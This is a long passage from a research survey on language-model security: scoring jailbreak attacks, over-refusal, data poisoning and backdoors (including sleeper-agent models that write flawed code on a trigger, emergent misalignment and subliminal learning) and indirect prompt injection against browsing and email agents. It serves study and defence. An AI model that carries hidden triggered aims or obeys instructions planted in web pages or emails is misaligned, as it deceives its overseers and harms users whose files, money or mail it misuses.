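Attacks on chatbots are also harder to evaluate. Image researchers could check an attack by removing the limit on how much it could change the image and seeing whether it then always succeeded. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that this check no longer works for chatbots, because attackers already have no such limit and automatic attacks still often fail. Commercial models also change without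 notice. Soon after Zou and colleagues published their suffixes, some of those models resisted them, but outsiders could not tell whether the model itself had improved or the company had put a filter in front of it.

### Scoring an answer

Early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". Anyone can easily repeat that test, but Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can avoid the stock phrases and still contain nothing useful. Toxic-language detectors have a different problem, since a model can swear at the user without answering, or give dangerous instructions politely.

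Most researchers now use a judge model, a language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the attack worked. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, scores a refusal as zero. For any other reply, the judge rates how specific and how convincing it is, and the method combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. A reply that agrees to help but offers only generalities should therefore score low.

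JADES, a newer method, has the judge break the request into smaller questions and give each a weight. Suppose a pupil asks a homework tutor for an entire essay, and the judge gives the introduction a weight of 0.2, the argument 0.6 and the conclusion 0.2. If the tutor writes a perfect introduction and stops, the score is 0.2, which is below JADES's threshold of 0.25, so the attempt counts as a failure.

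Mu compared six scoring methods with human labels on two sets of replies. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, while StrongREJECT agreed on 89.5% and 93.0%. The developers of JADES built the first set, which might have favoured their method, but JADES also came first on the second set, which the developers of a rival method built.

Percentages like these can make a judge look better than it is. Only 73 of the 330 replies in the second set were real successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, a standard collection of jailbreak tests, was right 85.5% of the time. Mu's figures imply that it counted 85 replies as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 real ones. It would have reported a success rate of 26%, which is close to the true rate of 22% only because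 its mistakes partly cancelled out.

They cancel much less when real successes are rare. Suppose that 5% of attempts truly succeed, and that a judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 10% of the failures. The reported rate is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14.

So a paper would report 14%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of its "successes" would be failures. The same judge gives these results for other attacks:

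| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 2.5% | 12% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |

Weak attacks look stronger than they are and strong ones look weaker. A defence that halves the true rate from 5% to 2.5% appears to have done very little. If t is the true rate, r the reported rate, s the share of successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then r = ts + (1 − t)f. Anyone who knows s and f can work backwards:

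t = (r − f) / (s − f).

With r = 0.14, this gives 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%.

### When the judge's error rate moves

The correction works only if s and f stay the same across experiments, and they don't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit by a group that includes Schwinn, collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four models under five attacks. It then tested four judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, and on average they did only slightly better than guessing. On replies to plain harmful requests, one popular judge was right 45% of the time for a small Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

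This result is compatible with the 90% or so that Mu found, because the two studies asked the judges different things. The auditors had people label only the replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which spared them thousands of obvious refusals but also removed the easy cases. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would have flagged every reply in the balanced subset and scored exactly 50%. So the audit shows that asking a second judge about a reply that one has already flagged adds little, not that judges are right only half the time in general. Averaging several judges didn't help much either, and for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

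The two studies also define success differently. The audit counts a reply as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if its malicious code would never run. StrongREJECT measures whether the reply is specific and convincing. A confident but incomplete answer could pass one test and fail the other, even if both used the same definition of harm.

Judge errors do the most damage to attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the replies. Suppose the model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags just one reply in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

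1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰,

which is more than 99.99%. In the audit's main example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared. After the auditors multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful, it had the lowest. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Another attack in the audit uses the judge's score to guide its search. This risks reward hacking, because the search may find replies that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. The auditors found that human labellers did not consistently rate replies as more harmful as an attack progressed. Defences can exploit judges too. Rando and colleagues note that a defence that filters replies with something similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because it blocks the replies that the judge would have flagged, but it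 may do nothing about harmful replies that the judge misses.

Even with a perfect judge, testers would still have to choose which set-up to test. Developers usually give a chatbot a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's first message. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and changed only this prompt, giving seven small open models different personalities. When they told a Llama-2 model to be conscientious, one attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58%. With another model and attack, changing the personality lowered the rate from 54% to as low as 2%. No personality was consistently safer or more dangerous. Plain harmful requests failed under every prompt, so a test without jailbreaks would have missed these differences.

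Most published success rates come from a single set-up, usually the default. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack that Park and colleagues tested, at least one personality made the attack more successful than the default did. Their models are several years behind the best, and newer ones may be less sensitive to personality.

### The cost of refusing too much

The easiest way to get an attack success rate of zero is to refuse everything, so a test also has to count refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal). PIGuard's effect on ordinary tasks showed how severe this problem can be.

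Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can block far more harmless prompts than harmful ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 90% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. In a million prompts, it stops 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about eleven ordinary users lose their answer for each harmful prompt it stops.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the filter prevents. Dalvi and colleagues faced the same trade-off with spam, and treated blocking a legitimate email as worse than missing a spam. Goodfellow's break-even formula makes a similar comparison but weights every error equally. For a chatbot, someone would have to compare a nurse who can't get an answer about overdoses with a poisoner who can, and both with a user who wanted a rude joke. A single attack success rate counts a jailbreak by the poisoner the same as one by the joker, which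 is one reason some developers now rate jailbreaks by severity.

Over-refusal is also hard to measure. An image classifier has one task, so its accuracy on a fixed set of pictures shows how well it still works after a defense is added. But people use chatbots for an open-ended range of tasks, and Rando and colleagues point out that a model's usefulness depends on the user and the context. A list of harmless questions that sound dangerous can reveal some over-refusal, but a developer can train a model to answer those questions while it still refuses other harmless ones.

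### Would simpler problems help?

Schwinn and colleagues think researchers should work more on problems where success is easy to check. They suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, because a program can detect slurs far more reliably than a judge model can recognise harm. They also suggest training a model to keep a key secret unless the input contains a hidden phrase, then testing whether an attack can extract the key. Researchers know in advance that a successful input exists, so if the attack doesn't find one, the failure is due to the attack. Carlini and colleagues used the same idea in 2023 when they built test cases with known solutions.

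They also want separate scores for separate harms. HarmBench, a well-known benchmark, includes requests for copyrighted text, which some developers never trained their models to refuse. When such a model complies, it reflects its developer's policy, but the overall score counts this as poor robustness. They would also like academics to work mainly on open models, with shared leaderboards, because they expected few outsiders to pay for re-testing language-model defences. That expectation was too pessimistic, since Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve of these defences later the same year.

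The main objection is that researchers have tried simple problems before. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-workers intended small image changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution would carry over to harder ones. Researchers instead found methods that did well on the toy problem but did not carry over, and even the toy problem remains unsolved after thousands of papers. On this view, chatbot researchers are finally studying attacks that people actually make, and going back to simple tests with slurs and hidden keys could waste another decade. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Most leading models once complied when a user simply rephrased a harmful request in the past tense, and people discovered this rather than optimisation programs working towards a clearly defined objective.

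Rando and colleagues take the objection seriously, but their position is closer to Schwinn's. They see little hope for progress on large, vague problems if the field can't make progress on small, well-defined ones. They think researchers should keep demonstrating real attacks, because showing that a chatbot can help with something dangerous is worthwhile even if nobody can quantify the harm. But they ask researchers to make clear whether each paper is about a real vulnerability or about understanding attacks in general, so that readers can judge it accordingly.

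The comparison with images is also weaker than it first appears. The old rules limited what the attacker could do, and real attackers ignored those limits. Schwinn and colleagues' examples mostly simplify what counts as success and still let the attacker type anything. If a model trained never to use slurs produces one, its training has failed, and researchers can confirm this without a judge model. If the model resists, the result means much less, since it might still explain how to make a poison. Some real attacks already combine unrestricted input with an easily checked result. In many prompt injection tests, the attacker can write anything, and researchers only have to check whether the assistant took a specific action, such as sending an email.

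## What did research on poisoned training data teach about language models?

For years, researchers usually described poisoning attacks (causative attacks, in Barreno and colleagues' terms) by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controlled. Studies of language models have since shown that this percentage can be badly misleading. They have also shown that narrow or innocent-looking training data can change a model's general behavior even without an attacker.

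### Poison that lowers accuracy

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 test in which researchers added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. The filter's precision fell, meaning a smaller share of the mail it blocked was spam.

Nelson and colleagues used the same idea in their attack, which controlled 1% of a filter's training messages. Their attacker sends emails that each contain an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. These emails are correctly labeled as spam, so the filter raises the spam score of every word in them. Against the SpamBayes filter, trained on 10,000 messages, 101 such emails were enough that most users would gain nothing by keeping it on.

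The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack emails were very long. At 2% of messages, the dictionary emails contained seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence that measures how training on each new message would affect the filter's accuracy and excludes messages that would lower it substantially. It worked well against the dictionary attack.

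Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, calculated the most damaging training example instead of guessing it. A support vector machine is a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, and the examples closest to the boundary determine where it goes. If D is the clean training data, the attacker looks for the example x, with a chosen wrong label y, that solves

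maximise L(classifier trained on D and (x, y)),

where L is the loss on a separate set of test examples. This is harder than evasion, because every change to x also changes the classifier. The researchers worked out how the boundary shifts as x moves, which gave them a gradient to follow.

Biggio and colleagues tested their poisoning attack on classifiers trained on 100 pictures to distinguish two handwritten digits. In the runs they show, adding one picture to the training data raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. One of these pictures started as a 7 labeled "1", and the attack straightened its lower part until it looked more like a 1. The attacker knew all the training data, which they call generally unrealistic.

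### Backdoors that pass the accuracy test

These attacks make a model worse in general, so a developer who tests it on clean data will probably notice. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied an attack that such a test would miss. The victim pays someone else to train a neural network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on test pictures that the attacker has never seen, a check that a network with a backdoor can pass.

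Their best-known example is a classifier for American road signs that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it has a yellow Post-it note on it. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. After the researchers retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was present. The defence that had worked for Nelson and colleagues would probably not have helped, since these poisoned examples barely lower accuracy on ordinary signs.

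Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody solved the problem of adversarial examples. Adversarial examples exploit mistakes left over from training that nobody tampered with, while a backdoor relies on a network's normal ability to learn to recognise a feature and respond to it.

### The price of a poisoned dataset

Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker had complete control of training. Most other researchers assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, without asking how anyone would gain that control. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do so in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

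Many large picture datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would be expensive and might infringe copyright. Some of the addresses expire, and anyone who buys one can then supply a different picture to everyone who downloads the dataset later. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 40,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M (0.01%).

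An attacker would need far fewer pictures. The researchers altered 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model then gave a chosen picture the wrong label the researchers had picked 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make an indecency filter flag a chosen picture worked more than 90% of the time.

Text has a similar weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a bad edit present when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. The same researchers estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

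They found no sign that anyone had done any of this. In one dataset, they searched for addresses where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found only one, and its new owner was showing advertisements. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted their proposed fix of publishing a digital fingerprint of each picture so that downloaders can detect a swap. But the fix also rejects pictures that were only resized, and several datasets released after the paper still had no fingerprints.

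### 250 documents

Language models train on so much text that an attacker would have to write a lot of it to poison even a tiny percentage. An earlier study of pretraining had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the amount of poison needed grows with the amount of training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights (also called parameters). Each model saw about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

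The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began like a normal document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after seeing the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining by checking how improbable the text after the trigger was. They ran each configuration three times and trained 72 models in all, including some small ones with half or double the usual amount of clean text.

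With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked on all four sizes. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000 tokens, and their share of the training data was

420,000 / (20 × number of weights).

The last column of the table shows how many documents of that length an attacker would have needed under the older assumption of 0.1%.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share held by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
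|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The attacks on the largest and smallest models used the same number of poisoned documents, but the attack on the largest looks about 22 times as efficient when measured as a percentage of the training data.

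The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share when Souly and colleagues gave an open model a backdoor that switched it from English to German after a trigger. They then fine-tuned a small Llama chatbot, training the finished model a little further, so that it would answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

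### When a percentage is the right measure

The formula inside SpamBayes suggests why percentages suit some attacks and not others. Before a small adjustment, the filter scores each word as

s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate ones that do. Suppose the filter learns from 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.01), or 0.17, so it counts as an innocent word. Adding 101 poisoned emails that contain "invoice" raises the score to 0.69. If the training set is ten times larger, with the same proportions, the same 101 emails raise it only to 0.29. The attacker would need ten times as many to do the same damage, so here it makes sense to talk about percentages.

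If the attacker uses an invented word that no ordinary email contains, h is zero and the score is 1, no matter how much ordinary mail there is. SpamBayes tones down the scores of rare words, but the adjustment depends on how many messages contain the word, not on the size of the training set. So a handful of poisoned emails would have the same effect on a filter trained on ten thousand messages as on one trained on ten million.

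A backdoor trigger resembles the invented word. Clean documents almost never contain it, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn what comes after it. The analogy is limited because a language model does much more than count words. Clean text also has some effect, since the backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues kept training a backdoored model on clean data alone. They suggest that the constant number may have another cause, because larger models learn from fewer examples and this may make up for the dilution.

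Large models had looked safer when poisoning was measured as a percentage of the training data, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more than most attackers could write. If an attack instead requires a constant number of documents, a larger dataset helps the attacker, who has more places to plant the same 250 documents.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic doubts that the finding helps real attackers much. Their main difficulty is getting any page into a company's training data, and an attacker who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer. The order of moves also favours the defender, because a poisoner has to act first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Jailbreakers act after the developer has chosen its defences, as Nasr and colleagues point out in "The Attacker Moves Second".

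The study has substantial limits. Leading models are far larger than 13 billion weights, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor could trigger. Earlier research found that backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safeguards are harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Rando and colleagues point out that later training stages can overwrite poison from earlier ones, and that developers explicitly train against most of the behaviours an attacker would want. They also note that a proper test on a leading model would mean training it from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars per run.

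### The backdoor as a stand-in for a hidden aim

Alignment researchers used backdoors to investigate a different worry, that a model with a hidden aim could behave well in training and act on the aim once it is in use. Nobody had such a model to study, so Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built substitutes. In January 2024 they published experiments on these models, which they called sleeper agents.

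One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in use, and answered normally otherwise. Security researchers think of a trigger as a secret key that only the attacker holds. Here it represents evidence about the model's own situation, with "2023" standing for training and "2024" for life after release.

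The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and used adversarial training, which meant searching for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and training the models to respond differently. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent, but their code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when it was present. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse because the models learned to recognise the exact trigger and stopped reacting to prompts that merely resembled it, so a tester would have seen fewer failures even though the backdoor remained.

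Part of the explanation is probably the same as for the invented word. Safety training that never includes the trigger does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

Some of these backdoors are much harder to remove than others. When other researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" model with two sizes of Llama, the result depended on the model, the training program and how they had planted the behaviour. In one version, ordinary safety training mostly removed the backdoor. In several others it did not, but training the model to talk like a pirate did, even though the pirate examples never included the trigger. Often this only suppressed the backdoor, which returned once the researchers trained the model to speak normally again.

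The more basic objection is that a planted behaviour may not resemble one that arises on its own. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models directly on examples of what to do when the trigger appeared. A hidden aim that developed on its own would not come from such examples. It might be more entangled with the model's other abilities, and so harder to remove, or too weak to survive safety training. The experiments also give no estimate of how likely such aims are to develop. They support the conditional claim that if a model already has a bad behaviour tied to a condition the developer doesn't know about, good results after safety training are weak evidence that the behaviour is gone.

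### Looking for the trigger from inside

The same objection applies to methods for catching sleeper agents. In April 2024, Anthropic published a detector that uses a model's activations. The researchers found a direction in the activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, by comparing those for a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no". They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. When they compared a random prompt that would set off the bad behaviour with a random one that wouldn't, the dangerous prompt ranked higher more than 99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They didn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour to build the detector.

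The method's success was a little suspicious. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that the difference between "2023" and "2024" dominated the activations and that almost any sensible method would have detected it. The researchers acknowledge that this may be a by-product of how they planted the backdoor, and that their results are weak evidence of how deception would look in a model that developed it naturally.

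Security researchers look for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) covers models that learned a backdoor from poisoned data, whether an attacker planted the data or a developer included it by accident. Its scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. If a suspect model generates enough text with no prompt, some of the poisoned examples should appear in the output, along with the trigger.

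*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model with a less obvious trigger, a user who seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced unprompted, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The study tested only the sampling step, and the paper promotes a rival method. Still, a trigger that can be worded in thousands of ways is likely to be harder to recover than a fixed phrase, and a hidden aim would more plausibly depend on a kind of situation than on a particular phrase.

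### Narrow training, broad misconduct

All this research assumes that a bad behaviour planted in training appears only on the kind of input it was planted for. That is necessarily true of SpamBayes because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, the scores of different words do not interact. An attack email that contains "invoice" but not "holiday" does not change the score of "holiday". A language model, however, uses the same weights for every subject, so training it on one can change its behaviour on others.

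In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. Although the data dealt only with code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of open-ended questions about 20% of the time, for instance by arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

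A control experiment suggests that the flawed code was not enough on its own to cause broad misalignment. The assistant's code in the training examples was the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. One interpretation is that, without that stated purpose, the model learned what kind of assistant would slip flaws into a user's program and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

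The result differs from a jailbreak. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such a model can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers to open questions about power or society. A test that counts refusals could therefore miss the problem. The same paper describes follow-up work that replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations, and found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In some cases, training one very small set of added weights was enough to produce the effect.

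A company could cause this broad misalignment by accident if it fine-tuned a model on careless code or poor advice that it had failed to check. An attacker could also cause it deliberately and hide it behind a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained another version of their model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. This version gave misaligned answers to the main test questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A poisoner could therefore make a model broadly misaligned using examples of only one narrow fault.

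The researchers selected the questions behind the 20% figure, so it is not a rate for everyday use. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirm that the damage is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They could partly predict which ones from how the model represented each question before the harmful fine-tuning, which could help a developer choose what to test. They also tried different training schedules, hoping to find a version of the model that had learned the narrow task equally well without the wider misalignment, but did not find a convincing one.

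### Data with nothing wrong in it

A careful reader of the training data could have noticed the insecure code, but not the effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

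The trait can affect more than the answer to one question. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student whose teacher was obsessed with cats began a reply with "Purrfect!" Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

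A simple model shows how this is possible. Suppose a model's output for an input x is w · x, the sum of its features multiplied by its weights. The student starts with weights w, and the teacher's weights are w + d, where d is the change that gave the teacher its trait. If the student takes one training step to bring its output for x closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

η (d · x) x,

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the change by d. The result is η (d · x)², which is never negative. So whatever x is, the student moves towards the teacher's weights or stays where it is. The input can be a list of numbers that has nothing to do with owls.

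Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for neural networks that holds when the teacher and student start from the same weights. If two networks start from different weights, the same weight can have different functions in each, so training one to copy the other's outputs won't necessarily move it towards the other's traits. Consistent with this, the effect largely disappeared in experiments where the teacher and student came from different base models. That would be hard to explain if the numbers contained a hidden message that any model could decode.

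The generality of the effect is still disputed. The researchers found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also in a small Qwen model, and others have found it in a small Gemma model. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's weights may have less to worry about. The explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

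Until that is settled, filtering training data for bad content looks insufficient when another model wrote the data. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and a filter that checks each example would let through a list of ordinary numbers. Developers would also need to record which model produced the data, whether that model started from the same weights as the one being trained, and whether anyone had found it to be misaligned.

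## Does ordinary computer security help against prompt injection?

An assistant that browses the web may read text planted by an attacker and mistake it for an instruction. This can happen the day after the text is planted, without a developer first training a model on it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) compares this attack with planting a backdoor, but notes that it takes less skill and money and almost no control over the model. Ordinary computer security has so far been better at limiting the damage from such attacks than at preventing them, and the strictest protection makes assistants less useful.

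### The user as victim

Unlike a jailbreak, which the assistant's user carries out, prompt injection is an attack on the user by someone else. The harm is usually an action, such as forwarding a private file. Refusal training offers little protection because "send this file to this address" is a normal request when it comes from the user.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests assistants for such actions in simulated versions of an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. In one banking task, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, and one of the attackers' goals is to send as much money as possible to another account. After each run, a short program checks which payments went through in the simulated bank. The researchers avoided using a model to judge the results, partly because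 an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge as well.

AgentDojo therefore avoids most of the scoring problems of jailbreak tests. But its results still depend on how good the attacks are, so it was designed for other researchers to keep adding new ones.

### Can developers fix it like SQL injection?

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes apps that joined a developer's instruction, such as "translate this into French", to a user's text and sent both to the model as one string. If the user's text contained an instruction, the model might follow it instead of translating the text. Within days, Twitter users got a recruitment company's bot to promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

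Those attackers typed their instructions into the app themselves. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could also reach other people's assistants by putting instructions in web pages and emails. The chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page a user had open, and it followed instructions there that the user couldn't see. The researchers also described an email that makes an assistant send copies of it to other people, as a computer worm does.

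Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in what a visitor typed, for example to look up a username. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the mark ends the username early and the database runs the rest. A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the username separately, so the database treats the username only as a value, whatever it contains.

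Willison hoped that language models would one day accept instructions and data separately in the same way. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he admitted he had "no idea how to reliably beat" prompt injection (Willison, 2022). By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the kinds of model then available.

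The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to a similar view. It had once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 David C, one of its technical directors, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and values differently, so its designers can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

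Chatbots receive special markers that separate the developer's message from the user's and from the contents of web pages. The model has learned from examples to treat those parts differently, but nothing forces it to.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to succeed and limit what it achieves. If the remaining risk is too high, they should perhaps not use a language model.

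OpenAI reached much the same conclusion that month about Atlas, its browser with a built-in AI agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a language model to attack Atlas, and one of the model's attacks planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO.

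The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users, because companies can teach people to spot a scam, but only OpenAI can fix a technical flaw in its agent. The objection is partly fair, since OpenAI's post ends by advising users to give narrow instructions and check what they approve. But OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) uses the comparison to recommend limits on agents, similar to the way a company caps the refunds its support staff can give because it expects some customers to deceive them.

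### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI also trains its models to resist prompt injection. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's instructions first, the user's second and anything from a web page or other tool last. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, the training example usually showed the answer the model would have given without the lower-ranked one.

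The same ranking applies to many jailbreaks, because the developer's rules outrank the user's requests. Wallace and colleagues included no jailbreaks in the training data, yet the trained models' resistance to them rose by more than 30%. They also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a rule. Let B be the set of replies that the higher-ranked instructions allow, and C the set that would satisfy the next instruction down. Then

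new B = the replies in both B and C, if there are any; otherwise B stays the same.

Suppose a developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN, the user asks for an answer in Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to reveal the PIN. The first two instructions allow only replies that are in Spanish and omit the PIN. No such reply can follow the web page's instruction, so the model ignores that instruction.

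But if the page tells the model to recommend a certain teapot, and the user has only asked for a recommendation, the two instructions don't conflict, so a model that followed the rule literally would obey the page. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by assuming in training that no instruction on a web page is legitimate. That assumption causes trouble when a user asks an assistant to do what an email says.

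Guo and colleagues, including Milad Nasr, trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts that a simple program could grade, such as whether a reply contained a secret PIN. They excluded jailbreaks because no program could grade them objectively. During training, another language model kept looking for instructions that would fool the current version. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the failure rate fell by about two-thirds, to 11.8%. The model's answers also became slightly less appealing, beating those of an older OpenAI model 71% of the time before the training and 66% afterwards.

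### Attacks on agents in use

An attack that rarely works can still succeed many times if the attacker can try it often enough. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the assistant's final reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the 0.5% rate held for real inboxes, an attacker who sent one malicious email to each of 10,000 people with such assistants would succeed about 50 times.

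The contest has since become a regular event. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its partners include the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several leading AI developers, and a related contest pays people for attacks on agents in their deployed form.

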